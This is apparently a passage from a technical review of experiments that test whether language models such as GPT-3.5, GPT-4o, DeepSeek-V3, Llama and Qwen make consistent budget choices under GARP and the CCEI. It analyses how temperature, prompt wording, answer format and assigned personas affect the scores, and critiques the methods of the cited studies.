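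However, the estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 followed the rule at most approximately. The fitted curvature for time is 0.466 with a standard error of 0.003, or 11 standard errors below 0.5. For money shared with a stranger, the curvature is 5 standard errors above 0.5. Treating similar runs as independent may make these standard errors too small, but the deviations go in opposite directions for different goods, so the description of the goods may have had some influence.

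Averages also don't show what the model did in individual rounds. Chen and colleagues plot those choices in their appendix, with a separate panel for each run. Each panel shows good A's share of the total quantity against the logarithm of the price ratio. If the proportional rule is right, the plotted points in all 400 panels should lie close to a single S-shaped curve. The share should be 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.8 when A's return is twice B's and about 0.94 when it is four times B's. Splitting the budget evenly would give 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8. Points scattered far from the curve, or clearly different curves for different goods, would refute the rule. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for the rule rests on fitted averages and three sample replies.

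A new experiment could separate a rule about numbers from a preference about risk. Suppose Asset A now pays out with a probability of two thirds rather than one half, and both returns are the same. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of the payout would put 80 points on A, because the best ratio is now

$$\frac{k}{100 - k} = \frac{(2/3)^2 \, m}{(1/3)^2 \, n} = \frac{4m}{n}$$

A chooser who only looks at the returns would still split the points 50 to 50. Researchers could similarly change the delay from a month to ten years. If GPT-3.5's allocations moved as a preference would require, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't only matching numbers.

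### Why a rough rule is enough

A model can get a perfect score without applying the proportional rule accurately. With two goods, it will get one if it never takes points away from a good when that good's return improves relative to the other's.

To see why, take two rounds with returns $(m_1, n_1)$ and $(m_2, n_2)$, and suppose A's relative return is higher in the first. The chooser puts a share $w_1$ of the points on A in the first round and $w_2$ in the second, with $w_1 \ge w_2$. Write $a = m_2/m_1$ and $b = n_2/n_1$, so that $a < b$. As a fraction of the budget, the second bundle would have cost $C_1$ in the first round, and the first bundle would have cost $C_2$ in the second:

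$$C_1 = w_2 a + (1 - w_2) b \qquad C_2 = \frac{w_1}{a} + \frac{1 - w_1}{b}$$

The two rounds conflict only if neither fraction is above 1 and at least one is below it. Replacing $w_1$ with the smaller $w_2$ can only lower $C_2$, so

$$C_1 C_2 \ge 1 + w_2 (1 - w_2) \left( \frac{a}{b} + \frac{b}{a} - 2 \right) \ge 1$$

The last step holds because a positive number and its reciprocal add up to at least 2. If the product of the two fractions is at least 1, either both equal 1 or at least one is greater than 1. So no two rounds conflict, and with two goods that also rules out longer cycles.

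A model can follow a crude rule and still score 1. It could round every proportional split to the nearest 10 points, or always put 60 points on the good with the higher return and 40 on the other. To violate GARP, it has to put fewer points on a good in a round where that good's relative return is higher. Even that doesn't always violate GARP, since a chooser who always buys equal quantities of both goods does it and still scores 1. The near-perfect scores therefore show little more than that GPT-3.5 responded to the two returns in a consistent direction.

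The result does count against one alternative explanation of the estimates, that a model switched at random between splitting its points evenly and putting them all on the better return. Such a model could also have an average curvature between 0 and 1, but it would often contradict itself. Suppose it split the points evenly at returns of 0.8 and 0.2, buying (40, 10), and then put everything on A at returns of 0.7 and 0.3, buying (70, 0). Each time, it could have bought the other bundle with points to spare, so the pair of choices violates GARP. Frequent switching of this kind is hard to reconcile with 81 to 95 clean runs out of 100.

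### Four later models

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the budget tasks for risky assets and for money shared with a stranger. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters. Each model went through 25 budgets 100 times for each pair of goods, at its default temperature of between 0.3 and 1.

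Wang and colleagues closely followed the procedure used in human experiments. They gave the models a worked example and comprehension questions, and told them that one round would determine a hypothetical payment. They asked for one decision at a time but kept all the earlier rounds in the conversation. They discarded invalid answers and asked again, but needed to do this in only one run, which used Llama.

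| Mean CCEI | Two risky assets | Self and stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People in comparable studies | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

Wang and colleagues compared the models statistically with the people from the GPT-3.5 experiment. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored significantly higher than these people with both pairs of goods, while Qwen did so only with money for a stranger. Llama scored significantly lower than people with the risky assets. A language model therefore does not always score high, even when there are only two goods and it can see its earlier answers. All four models still scored well above simulated random choosers.

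The two larger models had almost no room left to improve. GPT-3.5 had already averaged 0.998 and 0.997 on the same two pairs of goods, so GPT-4o's scores of 1.000 and 0.994 are not a clear improvement. The procedures also differed in temperature and in the use of a worked example. Researchers would need a harder test, such as one with more goods, to distinguish between strong models.

Wang and colleagues also report that all four models pass a version of the Turing test. They repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from the human sample, and asked which was more likely to belong to a person. A model passed if its score was at least as likely to be human in more than half of the draws. The most common human score is exactly 1, which 60.9 percent of the people achieved with risky assets. A model that always scores 1 therefore ties or wins every draw. Because the test compares only scores,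 a model can pass with choices that no person would make.

### Tests of newer models

There is little usable evidence on more recent models. *PyGAAMAS*, a software project from the French computer science laboratory LIRIS, includes a budget game with two assets, which each model played 30 times at temperature 0. Its documentation lists a perfect CCEI for GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3, and scores between 0.15 and 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1.

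The documented formula, however, calculates the budget incorrectly. It multiplies the points on each asset by the return per point and adds the results, but the real budget is always 100 points, and a higher return means a lower price. If the code follows the documentation, the score penalizes sensible choices. Suppose a proportional splitter allocates (80, 20) at returns of 0.8 and 0.2, and (20, 80) when the returns are swapped. In each round, the formula values the chosen allocation at 68 and the alternative at 32, so the CCEI is 32/68, or 0.47. The correct score is 1. A model that gave the same allocation in every round would get a perfect score from the formula. The LIRIS scores therefore don't distinguish consistent models from inconsistent ones, and they don't belong in the same table as the others.

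As of early October 2026, no budget test of a model released that year appears to have been published. The GARP tests of language models that Andrews listed in his August 2026 review dated from 2023 to 2025. The closest recent work is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which asks models to choose between two portfolios with stated expected returns and risks. It estimates a utility for each portfolio from the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, and tests whether the choices fit a single utility function. Each question offers two fixed options, with no prices and no budget to divide, so the experiment doesn't produce a CCEI to compare with GPT-3.5's.

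## How sampling temperature affects the score

Two experiments have varied the temperature in budget tests, and neither found a clear change in the average CCEI. This is a little surprising, because a model above temperature 0 draws its answers partly at random, and choosers who pick at random usually contradict themselves. Either the models' answers barely varied, or they varied and the CCEI didn't reflect it. For GPT-3.5, the second explanation fits the evidence better.

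### Logits as utilities

A language model's token probabilities come from scores called *logits*, one for each token, through a formula called the *softmax*. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(u_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j / T)}$$

At a given temperature, the odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than the other's, the odds in its favour are 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 to 1 at 0.5.

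Economists have long used the same formula to describe people's choices. In a *random utility model*, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the chooser takes whichever option has the highest total. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that the softmax is exactly such a model:

$$U_i = u_i + T \varepsilon_i$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The logits take the place of utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the shocks. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open-weight model's logits directly because anyone can inspect its internals.

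The proof works for any softmax, including one over the next word of a recipe, so it doesn't show that logits measure how good an option is. Logits are numbers, so they always give a transitive ranking within one prompt, and inconsistency can only appear between prompts.

The paper therefore sets conditions for treating logits as preferences. It asks models to choose between portfolios A and B with a single letter, and assumes that an option's logit is $\kappa V$ plus a constant shared by both options. Here $V = \mu - \beta R$, where $\mu$ is the expected return, $R$ is the average squared return and $\beta$ is risk aversion. The scale $\kappa$ must be the same in every prompt. Any bias towards one label must be a fixed amount, so that swapping the labels and averaging removes it. Return and risk must also vary separately enough across questions that their effects can be told apart.

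Under these conditions, the estimate of $\beta$ doesn't depend on the temperature. We can estimate $\kappa / T$ and $\kappa\beta / T$ from sampled answers, and dividing the second by the first cancels $T$ and leaves $\beta$. But the conditions hold only approximately. In all twelve models tested, adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the relative odds of choosing each of the original two.

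The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of noise in different models. The paper estimates $\kappa$ at 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B) and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B). If one portfolio is better by the equivalent of one percentage point of expected return, these estimates imply that at temperature 1 Gemma would pick it 81 percent of the time and Llama 51 percent, ignoring any bias towards a label.

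Budget choices fit this framework less well, because an allocation usually takes several tokens and the temperature acts on each one separately. A higher temperature also gives more weight to other answers to which the model already gave some probability, so an answer of 67 may change to 50 rather than to 66 or 68.

### What changed and what did not

In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the CCEI was similar at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 for every pair of goods, and the correlation between prices and quantities didn't change significantly either. The average fitted preferences also barely changed. For risky assets, the pooled curvature was 0.488 at temperature 0, 0.483 at 0.5 and 0.482 at 1.

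The differences between runs did grow. The table gives the standard deviation of the fitted curvature across runs.

| Goods | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risky assets | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.112 |
| Today and in a month | 0.072 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| Self and stranger | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.044 |

If two risky assets have returns of 0.8 and 0.2 and both payouts get equal weight, runs within one standard deviation of the mean would put between 73 and 85 points on the better asset at temperature 0, and between 68 and 89 at temperature 0.5. So the answers became more variable, but the CCEI hardly moved.

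For three of the four pairs, the spread is slightly larger at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, which is odd if temperature simply adds noise. With about 100 runs per setting, chance could explain differences this small. The 0.95 cutoff for these estimates may also have contributed by removing some of the noisiest runs.

Chen and colleagues describe the larger spread as greater heterogeneity in GPT's behaviour. That word suggests different tastes, but all the runs came from one model. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a study of models choosing hotel rooms, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) argue that the variation within one model and prompt is sampling noise, so they fit a single set of preferences to each pairing of model and prompt. Sampling noise better describes the extra spread at temperatures 0.5 and 1, but it can't explain the spread at temperature 0, which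 probably comes from the different price lists.

Wang and colleagues tested their four models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They found no significant effect on the CCEI in any model with either pair of goods (all p-values were above 0.1). They had calculated in advance that 24 runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 if scores varied as much as GPT-3.5's had. They used 100 runs per condition, so they would very likely have detected a large effect. Small effects in Llama are harder to rule out, because its scores were further below the maximum and probably varied more. The models could also see their earlier answers, which may have made the later ones less variable.

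### Why the index can miss noise

A chooser that divides 100 points between two goods in proportion to their returns puts about 67 points on the cheaper good at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1). Because the two budget lines cross at (33.3, 33.3), it violates GARP only if it puts fewer than 33.3 points on the cheaper good both times. Even if its answers vary widely around 67, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, an answer falls below 33.3 only about 5 percent of the time, and both do so about 0.2 percent of the time.

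Much smaller errors cause violations when the budget lines are nearly parallel. At prices (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), the lines cross at (47.6, 47.6) and the chooser aims to put 52 points on the cheaper good. The same scatter now produces a violation about one time in six, but these violations barely lower the score. If the chooser puts 45 points on the cheaper good in both rounds, it buys (45, 50) and then (50, 45). Each bundle would have cost 99.5 points at the other round's prices, so the CCEI is 0.995. Even a chooser that put everything on the more expensive good in both rounds would score 0.909.

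The general case shows why noise has so little effect. Let the prices be $(1, r)$ and $(r, 1)$, with $r > 1$, and suppose the chooser puts a share $\epsilon$ of its points too little on the cheaper good in both rounds. When this causes a violation, the loss is

$$1 - \text{CCEI} = \epsilon \left( r - \frac{1}{r} \right) - \left( r + \frac{1}{r} - 2 \right)$$

The first term is the cost of the errors, which grows as the prices move apart. The second is the safety margin of the proportional rule, which grows too. At the value of $r$ that does the most damage, the loss is

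$$2 - 2\sqrt{1 - \epsilon^2} \approx \epsilon^2$$

An error of 5 points in both rounds therefore costs at most 0.0025, an error of 10 points at most 0.01 and an error of 20 points at most 0.04. (Pairs where the same good is much cheaper in both rounds are less forgiving. When its return is around four times the other's, errors of 10 points can cost about 0.016.)

A test with 25 budgets has 300 pairs of budgets, and the worst cycle sets the score, so large errors will usually lower it, but small ones may not. An error of 4 or 5 points in both rounds of the worst mirrored pair would give a CCEI of 0.998, which is what GPT-3.5 averaged for risky assets at temperature 0. This low sensitivity to small errors is acceptable if the aim is to measure wasted money, but it makes the CCEI a poor measure of how much a model's answers vary.

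### Answers that the experimenters dropped

In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the share of invalid answers rose to 4.7 percent at temperature 0.5 and 9.8 percent at temperature 1. Chen and colleagues dropped these answers and analysed the rest. This may have made the test slightly easier at higher temperatures, because removing a choice only removes comparisons and so can never lower the CCEI. If the 9.8 percent refers to single rounds and the failures were scattered at random, only about 244 of the 300 pairs of rounds in each run would remain at temperature 1.

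Discarding invalid replies could also favour consistent answers, but it doesn't have to. Under a softmax, the odds between two valid tokens don't depend on any other token, so if each answer is a single token, discarding invalid replies and asking again samples the valid options with the model's own probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1.

Wang and colleagues also rejected replies whose points didn't add up to 100. Models probably make that mistake more often with splits like 67.3 and 32.7 than with 50 and 50, so discarding these replies would favour round splits. This can't have mattered much in their baseline, where only one run had any invalid answers, but it could matter for weaker models or at higher temperatures.

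A model can give an invalid answer without refusing. In the portfolio experiment, which used a temperature of 1, GPT-4o gave a valid letter 99.8 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Some models start a reply with a formatting mark such as an asterisk, which counts as invalid when the experimenter reads only the first token.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of invalid answers as a separate result. Only four of the twelve published experiments they reviewed did so. When researchers drop rounds without replacing them, readers should treat the CCEI as an upper limit on the score for the full set of rounds.

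### A stable average and a stable answer

A model can have a stable average preference without giving stable answers. The random utility model describes this, since the utilities stay fixed while the shocks are new each time. This matters when someone lets a model make a decision, because they usually get one answer rather than the average.

Averaging can even suggest a preference that no single answer reflects. Suppose a model tosses a fair coin in each round and spends all 100 points on either A or B. Its average bundle is (50, 25) at prices (1, 2) and (25, 50) at prices (2, 1). Someone who always splits the points evenly would buy these same bundles, which satisfy GARP. But if we sample one answer at each set of prices, a quarter of the time we will get (0, 50) and (50, 0), a pair with a CCEI of 0.50.

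Researchers could separate sampling noise from preference by asking about each budget many times in fresh conversations. The scatter of the answers at fixed prices measures the noise, and the change in the average answer across prices reflects the preference. A GARP test on a single repeated budget could not separate them, because GARP allows different choices from the same budget line, so even random answers would score 1.

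Pooling the repeated answers from several budgets would cause the opposite problem. If the chooser whose answers scatter around 67 points answered 100 times at each of the prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), two answers, one from each budget, would conflict only about 0.2 percent of the time, but the pooled set would contain a violation about 98 percent of the time. The score would therefore depend heavily on the number of repeats. It would be better to run the GARP test on the average bundle for each budget and report the scatter in points alongside the result.

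*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* already queries most closed models 20 to 50 times per menu. Open-weight models don't need repeated queries when the answer is a single token, because one pass through the model gives the probability of every possible answer.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a less informative shortcut because it gives the same answer whether the model's probabilities are 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. It also doesn't guarantee identical replies. Wang and colleagues note that small numerical differences between graphics processors can change the output. Some models don't support a temperature of 0, and Reusens and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-5 models out of their study for that reason.

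## How wording, answer format and assigned roles affect the score

Changing the prompt can lower a model's score far more than raising the temperature does. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the budget tasks in two other forms. The first stated prices as the number of points that return one dollar, such as 1.25, instead of the dollars that one point returns, in this case 0.8. This left the budgets unchanged. The second listed 11 bundles from the budget line and asked which was best.

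| Goods | CCEI, reversed price | Demand correlation, reversed price | CCEI, 11 options | Demand correlation, 11 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risky assets | 0.901 | −0.053 | 0.843 | −0.589 |
| Today and in a month | 0.884 | −0.116 | 0.908 | −0.497 |
| Self and stranger | 0.698 | 0.267 | 0.871 | −0.519 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.894 | −0.499 | 0.780 | −0.533 |

With the original wording, every average CCEI was at least 0.997 and every demand correlation was −0.951 or stronger. The worst result was for money shared with a stranger under the reversed price. In that case, 88 percent of runs scored below 0.9, and the average was 0.698, slightly lower than the average of about 0.72 for random choosers on these budgets.

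People's scores fell much less than GPT-3.5's on the same tasks. Averaged over the four pairs of goods, the reversed price lowered people's CCEI by 0.027 and GPT-3.5's by 0.154. The 11 options lowered people's CCEI by only 0.009, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and GPT-3.5's by 0.147.

### Why a reversed price might confuse the model

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each comprehension question 25 times with the reversed wording and again found no misunderstandings. One question required dividing 90 by 1.25, so the model could do the necessary arithmetic. The problem must lie in how it used the prices when it chose.

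Chen and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to splitting the points evenly. Phrases like "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing things, so a model given an unfamiliar task may pick the midpoint. But always splitting evenly satisfies GARP and gives a demand correlation of exactly −1. Random errors around an even split don't explain a correlation near zero either. If the returns are uniform draws from the permitted range, even dividing the points completely at random gives a demand correlation of about −0.4, because the same number of points buys less of an expensive good. To get a correlation near zero, GPT-3.5 almost certainly had to put more points on whichever good was more expensive.

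It would do that if it followed the same rule as before, dividing the points in proportion to the numbers in the message. When those numbers are returns, the rule favours the cheaper good. When they are prices, it favours the more expensive one. Suppose one point returns $m$ units of good A or $n$ units of good B, so the stated prices are $1/m$ and $1/n$. The points on A are then

$$k = 100 \cdot \frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/n} = \frac{100\,n}{m + n}$$

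and the quantities are equal, since

$$km = (100 - k)\,n = \frac{100\,mn}{m + n}$$

A rule of buying equal quantities at any prices would explain the flat demand for risky assets and for money today and in a month. It wouldn't explain the low CCEI, because a chooser who always buys exactly equal quantities scores 1, so the answers must also have varied around that rule.

They needn't have varied much. At prices (1, 3) and (3, 1), the two budget lines cross at (25, 25), which is exactly where this chooser buys. If it puts 21 points on the cheaper good both times when the rule says 25, it buys (21, 26.3) and (26.3, 21). Each bundle would have cost 89.3 points in the other round, so an error of 4 points has lowered the CCEI to 0.893. With prices $(1, r)$ and $(r, 1)$, putting a share $\epsilon$ of the points too little on the cheaper good both times costs

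$$1 - \text{CCEI} = \epsilon \left( r - \frac{1}{r} \right)$$

With the original wording, the proportional rule leaves room for errors like this one. It puts 75 points on the cheaper good at the same prices, so an error of 4 points causes no violation. The fall from 0.998 to 0.901 could therefore have happened without the answers becoming noisier, if they now scatter around a rule that leaves less room for error.

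The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's plotted choices under the reversed price as disordered and flatter than before, which fits. But the model tended to buy more of the expensive good when sharing money with a stranger (a correlation of 0.267) and less of it when choosing food (−0.499). The sample replies fit even worse. At prices of 1.25 and 5 points, the rule puts 20 points on the first good, but in the appendix's three replies, the model put 40 points on money today, 100 on itself and 80 on meat. These replies come from the comprehension stage, where the model also had to give a reason, so they may not be typical of the main rounds. Most likely, GPT-3.5 sometimes mistook a high price for a high return and sometimes read it correctly.

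### Choosing from a list

The 11-option format changes more than the answer. In the other formats the model sees the return or price of each good, but here it sees only the finished bundles. At returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the list runs from (0, 20) through (40, 10) to (80, 0). (The formula in the appendix is missing a pair of brackets and would, taken literally, put the options on a different budget line. The sample options in the prompts fit the correct version.)

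Chen and colleagues suggest that the model tends to pick the first or last option, which puts all the money on one good. Their plots do show many more choices at the ends of the budget line. This habit alone doesn't lower the score, because a model that always picked the last option would spend everything on good A and score 1. The score falls only if the model switches between the ends for reasons that have little to do with price. The demand correlations don't rule out such switching. They look like a moderate response to prices, but someone who tossed a coin between the two ends would also get about −0.5, because the calculation shifts 0.1 percent of the budget away from each end and the remaining variation then follows prices. However, a coin-tosser would have a much lower CCEI than GPT-3.5, so the model's picks had some order.

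Some of GPT-3.5's answers to the comprehension questions in this format also don't fit its original choices. Asked to choose between (40, 10) and (72, 2) for three pairs of goods, the model chose (40, 10) in all three printed replies. It gave balance as the reason in two of them, and the extra 10 dollars later in the one about money today and in a month. The utility functions fitted to its original choices rank (72, 2) higher in all three cases. There is only one reply for each pair, and the replies don't violate GARP, since both bundles lie on the same budget line. But they suggest that the fitted preferences are specific to the original answer format.

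### Four later models in other formats

Wang and colleagues tried a list too, with 21 options. They also tried putting all 25 budgets in one prompt for the model to answer in a single reply. In their baseline, the models answered one question at a time, with the earlier rounds still in the context.

| | Assets: baseline | Assets: one prompt | Assets: 21 options | Stranger: baseline | Stranger: one prompt | Stranger: 21 options |
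| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |

The two large models' consistency barely changes, while the two small models become less consistent in every column. With one long prompt, Qwen's score for risky assets is close to the average for random choosers on the GPT-3.5 experiment's budgets.

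Wang and colleagues conclude that discrete choices no longer do harm because of the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. That may be true, but their list was easier than the one GPT-3.5 received. Its options were divisions of points, such as (5, 95), and the message still stated the return on each asset. A model could ignore the list, work out an allocation as it did in the baseline and round it to the nearest 5 points. GPT-3.5 couldn't do this because its list left out the returns. Nobody appears to have tested GPT-4o with the harder list or the reversed price.

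Some smaller changes to the prompt also mattered. Removing the worked example made no significant difference for risky assets, but for money shared with a stranger it slightly raised GPT-4o's score and lowered those of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. Removing the hypothetical payment lowered GPT-4o's score for risky assets by 0.004. This version also told the models to find solutions they "like most", whereas the baseline prompt asked for ones that "maximize your payoff". The high scores evidently didn't depend on the instruction to maximize payoff, even though putting everything on the higher return maximizes the expected payoff and scores 1.

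Qwen also became less consistent when the experimenters multiplied both returns by the same number. For risky assets, its CCEI fell from 0.980 to 0.932 with returns 10 times as large, 0.899 with 100 times and 0.802 with 1,000 times. Each score comes from choices at one level of stakes, so a person who became more cautious as the stakes rose could still choose consistently at every level. Multiplying both returns also leaves their ratio unchanged, so a rule based only on that ratio would allocate the points the same way and get the same score. Qwen's answers must have depended on the size of the numbers in a less orderly way.

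### Does a model copy its earlier answers?

Qwen has its earlier answers in both formats, since even in one long reply the first nine are in its context when it writes the tenth. The drop in the one-prompt format therefore doesn't show that small models are consistent only when they have access to their earlier choices. If copying those answers were enough, Qwen would have done well in both formats.

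In a conversation, each answer comes directly after its budget, but in the long prompt all 25 budgets come first, and the model has to find the right one each time. A small model that mixes up the budgets would answer some of them with allocations meant for others, which would look like inconsistency. Wang and colleagues offer the broader explanation that a single prompt gives less support for reasoning in sequence.

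In a conversation, a model could also imitate more subtly, by inferring a rule from the earlier budgets and answers and continuing to apply it. There is good evidence that this adds little to GPT-3.5's consistency. Chen and colleagues made synthetic choosers by mixing answers from different runs, none of which had access to another's answers. These choosers violated GARP only 7.9 percent of the time for risky assets and 8.5 percent for food, compared with 5 and 8 percent for the real runs. The gap was wider for choices between money today and money in a month, at 26.3 against 11 percent. Most of the consistency under the original wording must therefore come from the model and the instructions that all the runs shared.

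The same check would be easy to run on the four later models. The first answer in each conversation has no earlier answers to imitate, so 25 first answers from 25 runs make a complete test if the prices differ between runs. Another option is to plant false answers in the conversation that show a chooser who always buys more of the expensive good. If the model continues the pattern, it is following the text rather than a preference of its own.

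### Roles and personas

Assigning a role has produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a decision maker who was female, male, a young child, elderly, Asian or African American, or who had an elementary school or college education. None of these roles changed the CCEI significantly. Wang and colleagues used the same eight roles and added six occupations, each with a list of typical tasks. They found no significant effect in any of 112 comparisons across four models and two pairs of goods.

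For GPT-3.5, this may be because the model hardly played the roles. The fitted weight on its own payoff was between 0.510 and 0.514 for all eight personas, compared with 0.512 without one, so a "young child" shared money with strangers just as an "elderly" person did. If a role doesn't change the model's choices, it can't change their consistency either. Chen and colleagues find it reassuring that decision quality doesn't depend on the persona's demographics, but the result is little evidence of how consistent the model would be if it really took on a character.

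The later models did respond to personas in other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' games about sharing money, contributing to a common fund and taking risks, personas changed the answers significantly in 35.7 percent of comparisons, and in 48.3 percent of those involving occupations. A role could plausibly change a model's preferences without making its choices less consistent, and these results fit that idea. Confirming it would require comparing the budget choices themselves across personas, not only their scores.

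Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite. He ran budget tasks on OpenAI's o1-mini with three kinds of role. The average CCEI was 0.916 for the basic agent, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Andrews cites this as evidence that expert roles substantially reduce GARP compliance.

The reported numbers are hard to accept. The basic agent had 99 violations in 100 sets of 25 choices, compared with 88 for the biotechnology expert and 100 for the economist, so by this count the expert roles made little difference. A second version of the basic agent had 70. The row for GPT, which Wen attributes to Chen and colleagues, lists 3 violations and an average CCEI of 0.873. If at most 3 of 100 runs contained a violation, at least 97 scored 1, and the average can't be below 0.97. The original experiment reported at least 0.997.

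The biotechnology expert's average has a similar problem. With 88 violations, at least 12 runs had none, and those runs alone contribute 0.12 to the average. The rest must have averaged less than 0.01. A chooser that spends all its points can't score that low in the original experiment's price range. The highest price there is ten times the lowest, so every bundle costs at least a tenth of the budget in any other round, and the CCEI can't fall below 0.1. A wider price range, unspent points or a calculation error could explain the figure, but none of these would be an effect of expertise.

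Wen explains the low scores as a "rationality shift", in which a specialist pursues the goals of its field, such as safety, at the expense of economic rationality. But narrow goals don't violate GARP. A biotechnology expert who spent every point on safety would score 1. To lower the score, specialization would have to make the agent's priorities unstable, and being a specialist doesn't imply that.

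The null results therefore deserve more weight, especially because the occupations Wang and colleagues tested are similar to Wen's expert roles. They don't show how o1-mini behaves, since neither of the other experiments included it. Running Wen's role descriptions through the same procedure as the other personas would be a fairer test.

### Consistency across wordings

All of these experiments calculate the CCEI within one wording or format at a time. A model could score 1 in each of them and still choose in ways that no single utility function explains. Take a model that divides its points in exact proportion to whatever numbers the message states. With returns in the message, it maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two quantities. With prices in the message, it buys equal quantities. Both rules score 1 alone, but they can conflict:

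| Wording | Prices | Points on A and B | Bought | Cost of (37.5, 4.17) | Cost of (10, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States returns | (2, 6) | 75, 25 | (37.5, 4.17) | 100 | 80 |
| States prices | (1, 9) | 10, 90 | (10, 10) | 75 | 100 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other bundle with at least 20 points to spare. The pooled CCEI is 0.80.

Researchers can test for this by putting choices from several wordings into one data set and running the GARP test on all of them. Andrews counts violations between paraphrases against the model, and recommends generating the formal problem first and then writing several descriptions of it. He also suggests using a second model to search for new problems that expose violations.

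Adding choices to a data set can lower its CCEI but not raise it, so comparing 50 choices from two wordings with 25 from one would be unfair. A fair test randomly assigns one of the two wordings to each of 25 budgets and compares the resulting score with the score for 25 choices from a single wording. If the mixed set scores lower than either wording alone, random variation in the answers probably isn't the cause, because it affects all the sets.

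Each wording should have its own prices, because choosing differently from the same budget, such as 80 to 20 in one wording and 20 to 80 in another, doesn't by itself violate GARP. Repeated budgets also create exact ties, which can keep a violation from lowering the CCEI. Repeated budgets are useful for a more sensitive measure, the number of points the allocation moves when only the wording changes.

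Whether such violations should count as incoherence depends on what was changed. Reversing how the price is stated or asking 25 questions together leaves every option in place, so a chooser with stable preferences has no reason to respond to either change. A list of 11 bundles removes options, so a different choice may only mean that the preferred bundle was missing.

If the prompt counts as part of the chooser, making different choices under different wordings is not inconsistent, but a score of 0.998 then describes only GPT-3.5 with one particular message. Users write their own messages, and someone who could choose the wording might profit from the differences. Testing choices pooled across wordings would be most informative for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, because they scored at least 0.994 in every format in the table above, which leaves little more to learn about them from scores within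 a single format.

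## How model size, reasoning and training affect consistency

Budget tests provide little evidence on whether larger models choose more consistently. In the baseline test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and only the two small models became less consistent when the answer format changed. But four developers built these models with different data and training methods, so size is only one possible explanation of the gap. Qwen also did better than Llama, although it has slightly fewer parameters. GPT-4o handled a list of options better than GPT-3.5 had, but its list was easier. The large models already score too close to 1 for a larger one to show any improvement.

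A better test would give the same budgets to several sizes of one model family, but nobody appears to have published one. Qwen2.5 would be a good candidate because it comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Experimenters could put all 25 budgets in one prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version scored much lower in that format, so larger versions would have room to score higher. For now, the evidence on size comes from choices that don't involve budgets.

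### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They asked most questions ten times at a temperature of 1, and put each pair in both orders. They then fitted a random utility model in which the utility of outcome $x$ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

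$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left( \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which equals 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices and found that the fit predicted left-out choices better for more capable models. In the largest models, preference cycles appeared in less than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

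Mazeika and colleagues describe these trends as effects of scale, but they plot them against accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A model that has trouble answering with a letter will do badly on MMLU and choose erratically between A and B, whatever its preferences. Their list of models includes all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, so plotting that family alone would remove many of the differences between models other than size.

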